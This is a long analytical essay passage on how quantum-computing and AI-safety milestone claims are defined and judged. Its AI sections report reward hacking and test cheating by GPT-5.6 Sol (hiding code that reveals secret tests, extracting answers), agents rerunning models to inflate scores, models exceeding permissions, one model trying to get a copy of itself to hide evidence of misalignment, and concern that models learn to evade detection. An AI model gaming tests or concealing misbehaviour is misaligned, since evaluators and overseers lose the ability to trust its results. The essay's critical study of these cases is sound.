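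The exponent is also less certain than the formula suggests. When the team deliberately added errors, the exponent was only about 80% of (d + 1)/2. This hardly affects the estimate of 1,457 qubits, which relies on the measured Λ, but it does affect predictions about better hardware. Google expected that halving physical errors would reduce logical errors at distance 27 by four orders of magnitude. The reduction is a factor of about 16,000 with the ideal exponent of 14, but only about 2,400 with 80% of that exponent.

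### Four meanings of "logical qubit"

Willow's logical qubit stored information and did nothing else. Other experiments have done operations on dozens of logical qubits but could not correct errors repeatedly. At least four different achievements go by the same name:

- **Error detection with post-selection.** The code reveals that something went wrong, and the researchers discard the run.
- **Repeated correction.** The machine checks for errors many times during a run and repairs them without discarding it.
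- **A logical qubit better than its parts.** The encoded qubit lasts longer, or its operations fail less often, than the physical qubits it is made of.
- **A full set of logical operations.** The encoded qubits can run any quantum algorithm while remaining protected.

An experiment can achieve any of these without the others. The last is difficult because no useful code allows every necessary logical gate to be done in the safest way, which is to act on each physical qubit in a block separately so that an error can't spread within the block. In flat codes such as the surface code, T gates take many extra qubits and operations, but without gates like these a classical computer can easily simulate the circuit. Some three-dimensional codes allow T gates to be done by acting on each qubit separately, but then another essential gate can't be done that way.

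In *The Physics of Quantum Information* (2022), Preskill described three results he was waiting for. The first was repeated rounds of accurate error checks, and the second was memories that improve sharply as the code grows. The third was logical two-qubit gates that are much more accurate than the best physical ones and keep improving with code size. The Willow experiment achieved the first two, although its memory improved by a modest factor of about two with each step up in code size. It did not include logical two-qubit gates.

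### Harvard and QuEra's 48 logical qubits

In December 2023, Bluvstein's team, from Harvard, the company QuEra and several partners, announced a processor with up to 48 logical qubits. The physical qubits were rubidium atoms held by laser beams, which can also bring any two atoms together.

The 48-qubit experiment used 16 blocks of eight atoms, with three logical qubits in each block. This code has distance 4 against one type of error but only distance 2 against the other, so it can detect errors of the second type but not correct them. The team ran a sampling circuit with 228 logical two-qubit gates and 48 logical three-qubit gates, checked for errors at the end, and discarded runs that appeared to contain them.

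The full circuit scored about 0.1 on the linear cross-entropy benchmark that Google had used. Bluvstein and colleagues estimated that they could not have scored as high with unencoded atoms. They could calculate the score directly because they had chosen a circuit that a classical computer can simulate in about two seconds per output string.

Discarding runs accounts for much of the benefit. In a 12-qubit version, the score was 0.16 across all runs and 0.62 across only the runs with no failed checks. In a separate experiment that entangled four logical qubits, discarding half the data raised the fidelity from 72% to about 90%, and the strictest filter raised it to 99.85%.

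The 48 logical qubits therefore demonstrated error detection, and they outperformed the physical qubits they were built from at this particular task. The circuit did not correct errors repeatedly, which the team named as a key future milestone. It also lacked a full set of operations, because the code included one essential gate only at the start and end.

The number of logical qubits on the same machine also depended on the code. The team made 40 logical qubits from 280 atoms with a distance-3 code, but two with a distance-7 surface code. It tested a gate between two surface-code qubits at distances 3, 5 and 7. The results improved with distance when a decoder treated the two logical qubits jointly. The same data got worse with distance when a conventional decoder treated each one separately, partly because the team had prepared the larger codes in a way that let errors spread. One of the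 Willow referees thought the experiment less conclusive than Google's because it had only one round of checks.

### "800 times" better

In April 2024, Microsoft and Quantinuum reported logical error rates up to 800 times lower than physical ones. *Demonstration of logical qubits and repeated error correction with better-than-physical error rates* (Paetznick, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which ran on Quantinuum's H2 processor. The team encoded two logical qubits in each block of 12 physical qubits, entangled two blocks and checked whether measurements of the entangled pairs agreed as they should. This code has distance 4, so it can correct one error and detect two.

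The same test on unencoded qubits failed in 125 of 16,000 runs, or 0.8%. The encoded test began with 22,000 runs, but the team discarded 6,517 because checks during the preparation of the pairs had failed. Of the remaining 15,483, 26 gave the wrong answer, an error rate of 0.17%, which is 4.7 times better than the unencoded test.

The team then discarded another 74 runs in which the decoder could not determine which of several errors had occurred. None of the other 15,409 runs gave a wrong answer, so all 26 wrong answers must have come from those 74. Discarding this half a percent of the runs raised the improvement from 4.7-fold to 800-fold.

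No errors were left, so the 800 figure depends on how one estimates a rate from zero events. The team estimated 0.001%, with an upper limit of 0.016%, at which the improvement is about 50 times. The data support a claim of "at least 50 times, after discarding 30% of the runs" better than a claim of 800 times.

The paper also tests repeated correction. It compares each round with two simple physical operations, which is why the improvement is a range.

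| Rounds of correction | Runs kept | Share discarded | Logical error rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,008 of 10,000 | 30% | 0.017% | 25 to 58 times |
| 2 | 7,294 of 14,548 | 50% | 0.3% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| 3 | 3,588 of 10,000 | 64% | 0.5% | 2.4 to 5 times |

If the share of runs discarded kept growing like this, about one run in 30 would survive ten rounds, and practically none would survive 100. Paetznick and colleagues reply that most of the loss comes from preparing fresh encoded qubits, before they join the computation. A larger machine could prepare spares separately and use only the good ones, so failures would require extra hardware instead of a restart.

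This is a good argument for most of the discarded runs, but not for those discarded later. The later discards made up 1% of the prepared runs after one round, 3% after two and 11% after three. Even if 4% of runs were discarded per round, a computation with 1,000 rounds would almost never finish.

The experiment showed logical qubits with lower error rates than the physical qubits they were made from, even without the final filter. It also included repeated error correction, but this relied on post-selection, and the improvement after three rounds was closer to a factor of 3 than to 800.

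### Claims since 2025

The Harvard group came closer to combining the four achievements in 2025, using a machine with up to 448 atoms. The group reported that the logical error rate of its surface codes fell by a factor of about 2.1 when the distance increased by two, in a test with four rounds of correction. This is about the same Λ as Willow's, though over far fewer rounds. The group also demonstrated the components of a full set of logical operations, but in separate experiments with different codes, so no single computation had all the protections together.

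Quantinuum launched Helios, its 98-qubit machine, in November 2025 and reported 94 entangled logical qubits with error detection and 48 with error correction. Encoding 94 logical qubits in 98 physical ones leaves at most four independent checks. These have 16 possible results, too few to distinguish the 294 possible single errors (three basic kinds on each physical qubit). Encoding 48 logical qubits leaves room for enough checks to locate an error. Quantinuum labelled both counts correctly, but a headline with the larger one would wrongly suggest that the machine corrected errors on 94 logical qubits.

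Hangleiter wrote in September 2026 that machines with 100 logical qubits and up to a million operations were under construction. In an earlier blog post, *What is next in quantum advantage?*, he had defined the same stage as 100 logical qubits with perhaps 100,000 gates, which he judged to be at least a factor of ten short of the first applications. Running a million operations instead of 100,000 would require an error rate about ten times lower.

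### What it would take to break RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used encryption standard that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm. According to Hangleiter, cryptographic problems of this kind would take billions of logical gates and at most a few thousand logical qubits.

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that the computation would take under a week, assuming a physical error rate of 0.1% and a cycle time of one microsecond. A week contains about 600 billion such cycles, so a thousand logical qubits would go through about 6 × 10¹⁴ cycles in total. Each logical qubit's error rate per cycle therefore has to be around one in 10¹⁵ for the computation to have a good chance of success.

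Willow's logical qubit fails about once in 700 cycles. After 1,000 cycles, or about a millisecond, reading it is hardly better than guessing. A chip with several thousand such qubits would have more than enough of them to factor RSA-2048, but their error rate would be too high for the computation to work. Even the error floor that Google found in its repetition codes, one error in 10¹⁰ cycles, is about 100,000 times too high for this task.

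The number of physical qubits can also mislead if it is given without the run time. Gidney and Martin Ekerå had earlier estimated that factoring would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In the newer estimate, it takes less than a twentieth of the qubits but up to 21 times as long. Both estimates come to about 160 million qubit-hours, if we take the upper limits of the newer one. The newer estimate is still important progress, because a machine with a million qubits is much easier to build than one with 20 million, but it doesn't mean that factoring became 20 times easier.

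A useful claim about logical qubits includes how many there are, how often each fails per operation, which operations they can do and for how long. It should also include the share of runs the researchers discarded.

### Microsoft's topological qubits

The experiments described so far leave no doubt that the physical qubits exist. For Microsoft's own hardware, critics dispute even that.

Microsoft hopes to avoid most of the overhead of error correction with topological qubits, whose physics should protect them from errors. The idea is to cool a tiny semiconductor wire coated with a superconductor until a state called a Majorana zero mode forms at each end. The modes would store information jointly, so a disturbance at one end could neither reveal nor change it, much as a single error can't change a logical qubit in a surface code.

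Physicists can't observe a Majorana mode directly, so they look for electrical signatures, but flaws in the material can produce ordinary states with similar ones. In 2018, a team at Delft University of Technology that included Microsoft researchers reported a strong signature in the *Nature* paper *Quantized Majorana conductance*. Theory predicts a specific value for the conductance at the end of the wire, which measures how easily current flows into it, and the team's measurements appeared to settle at that value.

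Two physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, asked for the underlying data and found that the published figures had left out measurements that didn't fit. The team retracted the paper in March 2021 and apologised for insufficient scientific rigour. Independent experts asked by the university to investigate found no sign of deliberate fabrication and thought the researchers had been carried away by excitement.

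In February 2025, Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip that it said had eight topological qubits and a design that could scale to a million. A related paper, published in *Nature* the same day, showed that the team could measure whether a device contained an even or odd number of electrons, an operation that topological qubits would need. But the measurement didn't establish that the states in the device were topological, and the journal's editors stated in the peer review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes. The press release gave readers little indication of these limits.

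Microsoft also relies on a test called the topological gap protocol to decide whether a device is in the right state. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued in 2025 that its result can depend on the range of measurements the analyst feeds into it. Microsoft rejected his criticism and presented further data at a physics conference that March, but several prominent critics remained unconvinced.

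The parity measurement was a technical advance, and the critics haven't shown that the modes are absent. But the burden of proof is on Microsoft, especially after the retraction. If the states are ordinary, the chip has no topological qubits, however well its eight devices work. A convincing demonstration would store information in a topological qubit and show that its lifetime improves as topological protection predicts. Google provided the same kind of evidence when it measured Λ.

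### DARPA's test

DARPA launched its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to determine whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. The test doesn't mention qubits, so a company can't pass by defining them generously.

The initiative has three stages. In Stage A, which lasts about six months, a company describes a machine that could plausibly meet the goal. In Stage B, planned to last a year, it presents a research plan, and government experts look for reasons the plan might fail. In Stage C, an independent team tests the hardware. DARPA doesn't rank the companies against each other, so all of them could pass, or none of them.

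DARPA named about 18 companies for Stage A in April 2025. In November 2025 it announced that 11 had advanced to Stage B, including IBM, Quantinuum and QuEra. In February 2025, DARPA had chosen Microsoft and PsiQuantum for the final phase of an older pilot programme with the same aims as Stage C.

DARPA selected Microsoft in the same month as the Majorana 1 announcement, and the company cited the selection as support. The selection is some evidence for Microsoft's claim, because DARPA's reviewers can examine data that outsiders never see. But the reviewers were judging whether the company's plan deserved further testing. They did not certify that its topological qubits exist. Likewise, selection for Stage B shows only that experts found a company's concept plausible on paper.

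The final test is also open to interpretation. Cost could mean only the price of running the machine, or it could include the billions spent developing it. Value is harder to define, since it depends on which problems customers would pay to solve and how well classical computers can solve them by 2033. A machine that could break RSA-2048 might be worth a great deal to an intelligence agency without earning revenue. DARPA will have to settle these questions before it can say anyone has passed, and it would be better to publish the answers before the machines are ready.

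## Milestone claims in AI and AI safety research

DARPA's test of quantum computers has an outside judge, but AI companies tend to set their own milestones and decide whether they have met them. Some of these milestones concern capability (what a system can do), and others concern safety (whether it will do what it should). One well-documented success can establish a capability, as one shot did for fusion ignition, but passing many tests can't establish safety in the same way.

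### Superintelligence in four years

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the goal as solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person. It would then run that system on vast amounts of computing power to solve the rest. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, and AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, also describes the automated researcher as "trustworthy". The system would need to be trustworthy because people would rely on its answers to questions they couldn't check themselves.

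Only the deadline, July 2027, was definite. OpenAI didn't list the core challenges or specify which humans and which tasks "roughly human-level" referred to. It came closest to a criterion in a footnote, which explains that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community". This at least lets people outside OpenAI judge the result, but a community has no procedure for reaching a verdict. In Hangleiter's poll, quantum researchers were still divided seven years after the first claim of quantum advantage.

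OpenAI planned to train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. The announcement did not say how many of these models the team would build or what share it had to catch. Setting both numbers in advance, and having outsiders build some of the models, could have made this part of the plan a proper test.

OpenAI did promise a specific amount of resources, 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over the next four years. Even this was ambiguous. A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. The company also expected many teams to contribute, and could have counted their compute toward the 20%. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised compute. Both leaders resigned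 in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, ten months into the four years, so nobody had to judge whether it had succeeded.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, set a narrower safety target for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model as it works. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that people can't stop the technology but can steer it. The target, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), is to reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027. Success is hard to verify because nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell whether a method has found 60% of them or 6%. Researchers could estimate the percentage by planting known flaws in models and counting how many the method finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves.

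### The automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had met the first goal. The post defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

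The phrase "under human direction" in the September definition does not seem to be a retreat of the kind Helion made, because the definition is close to what Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described that spring. In March 2026 Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying his interview in MIT Technology Review, described a system that would handle small research problems "by itself", but in that interview Pachocki had spoken of delegating tasks that take a person a few days. Another interviewer asked him that spring how he would know when OpenAI had reached the milestone. According to The Transcript Desk, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he named how long the system can work autonomously and how specific the task has to be. He expected people to keep supplying specific ideas, and did not expect a system that year that could act on "Go solve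 alignment". He never gave a number for how often the intern had to succeed or for how much help it could have.

Much of OpenAI's evidence measures how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was spending over $600 a day on them, at the prices outside customers pay, and the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI warns that such figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

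Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluded cases with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the rest by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks would take a person at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks of a few days, and OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

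Whether this counts against the claim depends on how human effort is counted. The definition allows human direction and doesn't distinguish between rescuing a failing run and giving a clear instruction at the start. A stricter account would subtract the hours people spent steering the agents from the hours the agents saved. That accounting would fit the original goal, since The Decoder reported in 2025 that the intern was supposed to speed up human research significantly. OpenAI says only that its findings fit a common impression among its staff that research is going faster.

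Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI argues that measurement is at an early stage and that publishing its own figures informs the public and helps the field move towards shared standards. It also wants governments to require companies to track such progress publicly. That would produce more figures but no independent assessment. Letting outsiders grade a random sample of the tasks would be a modest improvement.

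By November OpenAI had more specific numbers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's claims that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and that they pass 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The figures are still OpenAI's own, but they are better milestones than "intern". Next year's result can be compared with the 46% because the task length and the amount of human help are specified.

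### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic came closer to building what OpenAI's disbanded team had wanted. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

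For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

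share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

In Anthropic's summary, the share of the gap closed ranges from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The hidden benchmark makes this claim much easier to assess than OpenAI's. However, the study has no threshold for success, and closing 26% of a gap leaves most of the failure in place.

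To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours proposing methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score after each.

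Taking the best of 150 methods also inflates the result, as the paper acknowledges. If all 150 were equally good and their scores had random errors of about 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The agents evidently tried to exploit this effect. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were attempts to rerun the same model to get a better score.

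Anthropic chose a comparison that favors the AI agents for the headline example in its summary. The summary reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of the human proposals, whereas the 85% is the average of the final results of whole searches. The summary also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%. On three of the other comparisons, the human side was very weak, because no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

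Anthropic writes that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but the capability check is looser than this suggests. According to the full paper, a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, and the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, in five by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically clear, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten.

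Chen and colleagues prefer to interpret their result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The costs support this. At the paper's figure of $4 per agent-hour, a full search by five agents costs about $960 plus the hardware, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

The choice of problems is a bigger limit. The team picked failures that benchmarks already measure, partly to limit the damage from flawed human judgement. OpenAI's 2023 plan needed a researcher for problems that people can't easily check, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to those problems. They tried one harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model.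 The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out difficult conversations with another. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here the agent was optimising the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Capability claims can depend on definitions even when an outside group does the measuring. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

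In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code that revealed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
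|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

At 11.3 hours, Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. At 270 hours it would have been far ahead of both.

METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task, so its standard rule scores cheating attempts as failures. This may understate what a model can do, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Scoring these attempts as successes credits the model with work it never did. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit is over a year of continuous work. The two higher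 estimates are also well beyond the length of the longest tasks in the set.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. It also noted that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even the standard figure partly reflects how METR wrote its instructions.

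METR was not fully independent either, because it had signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. It also says that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

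ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game and stores what has happened so far. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results for OpenAI's new model with two harnesses. The rows below show different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

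| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness at full effort.

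ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it makes scores comparable, because every company's models get the same minimal interface. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and it also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only that interface.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the opposite case in July. It said that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped old moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work the game out afresh each turn. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products let them do so. When the company restored both kinds of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

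Both arguments are sound, because the Standard harness is better for comparing models and the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer gets. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how people mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%. OpenAI's launch page used the 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated.

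The higher score looks less exceptional now that a software vendor, Strands Agents, has claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the standard one. If that holds up, harness design can lift quite different models to nearly the same score, and a result close to 100% is little evidence of which model is better.

The human baseline is also easy to misread. ARC Prize sets it for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a model can beat a typical player without scoring 100%.

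ARC Prize has handled the dispute sensibly. It now reports both results and labels each with the harness used. When it launched the benchmark, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra's score was nearly perfect.

### When a safety score improves

OpenAI published a safety score on the same launch page as Astra's capability scores. The score comes from a test OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

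A result of zero failures can't be interpreted without the number of trials, as was also true of Microsoft and Quantinuum's logical qubits. No failures in 100 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. These upper limits apply only to situations like the ones in the test, which OpenAI modelled on an incident it already knew about.

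Even with a large sample, it would be unclear why the score had improved. It is hard for a model to get a high score on unfamiliar puzzles without some real ability to solve them, but it could get a perfect score for good behaviour either because it respects its limits or because it recognises the test. METR had raised this problem in June, before OpenAI released Astra. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would therefore probably notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It had already seen Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported a case of the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release can't show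 whether a model has improved or has only become better at hiding misbehaviour, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

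## How far the comparison with safety research holds

The history of fusion and quantum computing suggests an argument about how to set milestones for AI safety.

1. Most of the disputes arose because somebody had left open the system boundary, the comparator or the evidence that would count.
2. Claims were easier to judge when somebody had fixed these things beforehand.
3. Safety milestones leave the same things open.
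4. Safety researchers should therefore fix them before claiming a milestone.

Other writers have made similar comparisons for other purposes. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, compares AI alignment with quantum computing to ask what a field needs to make progress at all. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) compares safety research with quantum gravity, which physicists have also pursued for decades, but points out that AI could do serious harm if breakthroughs come before the safety work is ready. *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* is about how soon AI will match people, and *Racing towards fusion and AI* is about how much it matters who gets there first. None of these comparisons is about how to word a milestone, so critics have not yet tested the argument above. *Analysis of key AI analogies* gives a more general reason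 for caution, since it examines seven popular analogies for AI, including nuclear fission, and finds that no precedent closely matches AI.

### What the disputes were about

Hangleiter answers six objections to his view of quantum advantage, and at least four are about what should count as an advantage. One critic complains that researchers chose gates to suit their own machines. Another says that Hangleiter redefined the task afterwards, and a third rejects evidence that depends on assumptions about the device. A fourth thinks he is too strict and would count any task whose classical computing time grows exponentially. Hangleiter replies that five qubits would have been enough by this standard. The other two objections raise factual questions about whether a noisy version of the task is hard for classical computers and whether error rates can keep falling as machines grow.

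Clearer definitions would not have prevented some of these disputes. The 2018 paper on Majorana modes left out measurements that contradicted it, and Kalai's suspicions about Google's calibration are also about data. In 2013 Livermore already had a good definition of scientific breakeven, partly its own, when the head of its laser programme used the phrase for something easier to achieve. The definition helped only once outsiders held the laboratory to it.

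### Whether fixed definitions helped

The December 2022 announcement comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of agreed definitions. Officials claimed both "ignition" and a "net energy gain" for the same shot. An outside panel had defined ignition in 1997, and hardly anyone disputed that the shot met that definition. Nobody had agreed on what "net energy gain" included, and that claim drew complaints at once.

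This is only one case, and a ratio of two measurable energies is unusually easy to define. Google also chose its task and its score before the 2019 experiment, but its claim did not hold up because the best classical method kept improving. Helion published its goal of net electricity and later rewrote it. Setting a definition in advance seems to help most when the threshold is fixed and the claimant can't change it.

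### Whether safety milestones have the same gaps

OpenAI's four-year alignment plan and Amodei's target for interpretability both lacked a way to tell how much of the problem had been solved.

Individual studies are often more careful. In September 2025, OpenAI published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, based on joint work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because that is hard to measure, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, and had different people build the tests and the training environments.

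That settles the quantity to measure and much of the evidence. But the post gives no threshold for success, and OpenAI and Apollo judged the result themselves. So the premise holds for headline goals but only partly for the research behind them.

### Fixing the wrong target

A definition chosen early may also be a bad one. If researchers had committed to Google's 2019 score alone, they might have spent years improving programs that get high scores without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Hangleiter defends his later definition by arguing that what researchers have learned since the first experiments should affect how they judge those experiments.

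More fundamentally, alignment itself may be the wrong target. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, and that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, researchers could meet a perfectly worded alignment milestone and make the world less safe. But a vague milestone would have the same target, and the mistake would be harder to spot.

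The worry about exploratory work is more convincing. At the National Ignition Facility, the designs that eventually worked emerged in the years after managers set aside the ignition target. A young field like AI safety probably needs more freedom to explore than laser fusion did.

Both problems seem manageable if the rule applies to public claims of achievement and not to research in general. A team can explore freely, then write down its definition before the experiment it intends to announce. If the definition later proves bad, the team can replace it, as long as it also reports whether the result met the old one. Livermore did roughly this in 2022, when it claimed ignition by the Lawson criterion and showed in the same table that the result did not meet the 1997 definition.

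### Theory that connects milestone and goal

Researchers can calculate how a fusion milestone relates to a power plant. Wurzel and Hsu note that in magnetic confinement, the temperature and the product of density and confinement time together correspond to a single value of scientific gain. Simple arithmetic then gives the electricity a plant could sell. Quantum computing had its theory before it had useful machines. According to *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), theorists had firmly established by late 1996 that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently simulate an ideal one if the noise is weak enough and not too strongly correlated. Google could therefore use Willow's error rates to estimate how many physical qubits a much better logical qubit would need.

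Nobody can do that kind of calculation for AI safety. If a model deceives its testers in 0.4% of cases, no accepted theory converts this into the chance that a more capable successor will be safe. Experts looking at much the same evidence reach very different conclusions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one researcher quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, and that another cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that most current models are pretty well aligned but expresses great worry about future ones. A contributor to *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the work might be 10% done.

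Aaronson thinks a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers need some way to find out when they are wrong. In his view, alignment had neither for decades. He warns that without that feedback, researchers risk working on whatever their field's influential figures call important. He became more optimistic once there were language models to experiment on. In an interview with Filan (2023), he added that deep learning had made enormous progress from data with almost no theory to explain it.

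So safety research can advance without a theory, but its milestones will mean less. Aaronson makes a similar point about P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. People have solved many problems that seem to be necessary steps towards an answer, but this puts no upper limit on how much work remains. Defining a safety milestone in advance lets people check whether a team has reached it, but doesn't tell them how far away the goal is.

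### One success and one failure

One successful shot proved that laser fusion could reach breakeven. By contrast, a thousand honest answers don't prove the claim "this model never deceives its users", because the model could still lie later, and a single lie would refute it.

The contrast is weaker for quantum computing, where one good new classical program can refute a claim of advantage. But claims about logical qubits concern error rates, so a single error doesn't refute them. Safety researchers can also make claims about rates, in which case they need to work out how many trials to run.

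Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases. The probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

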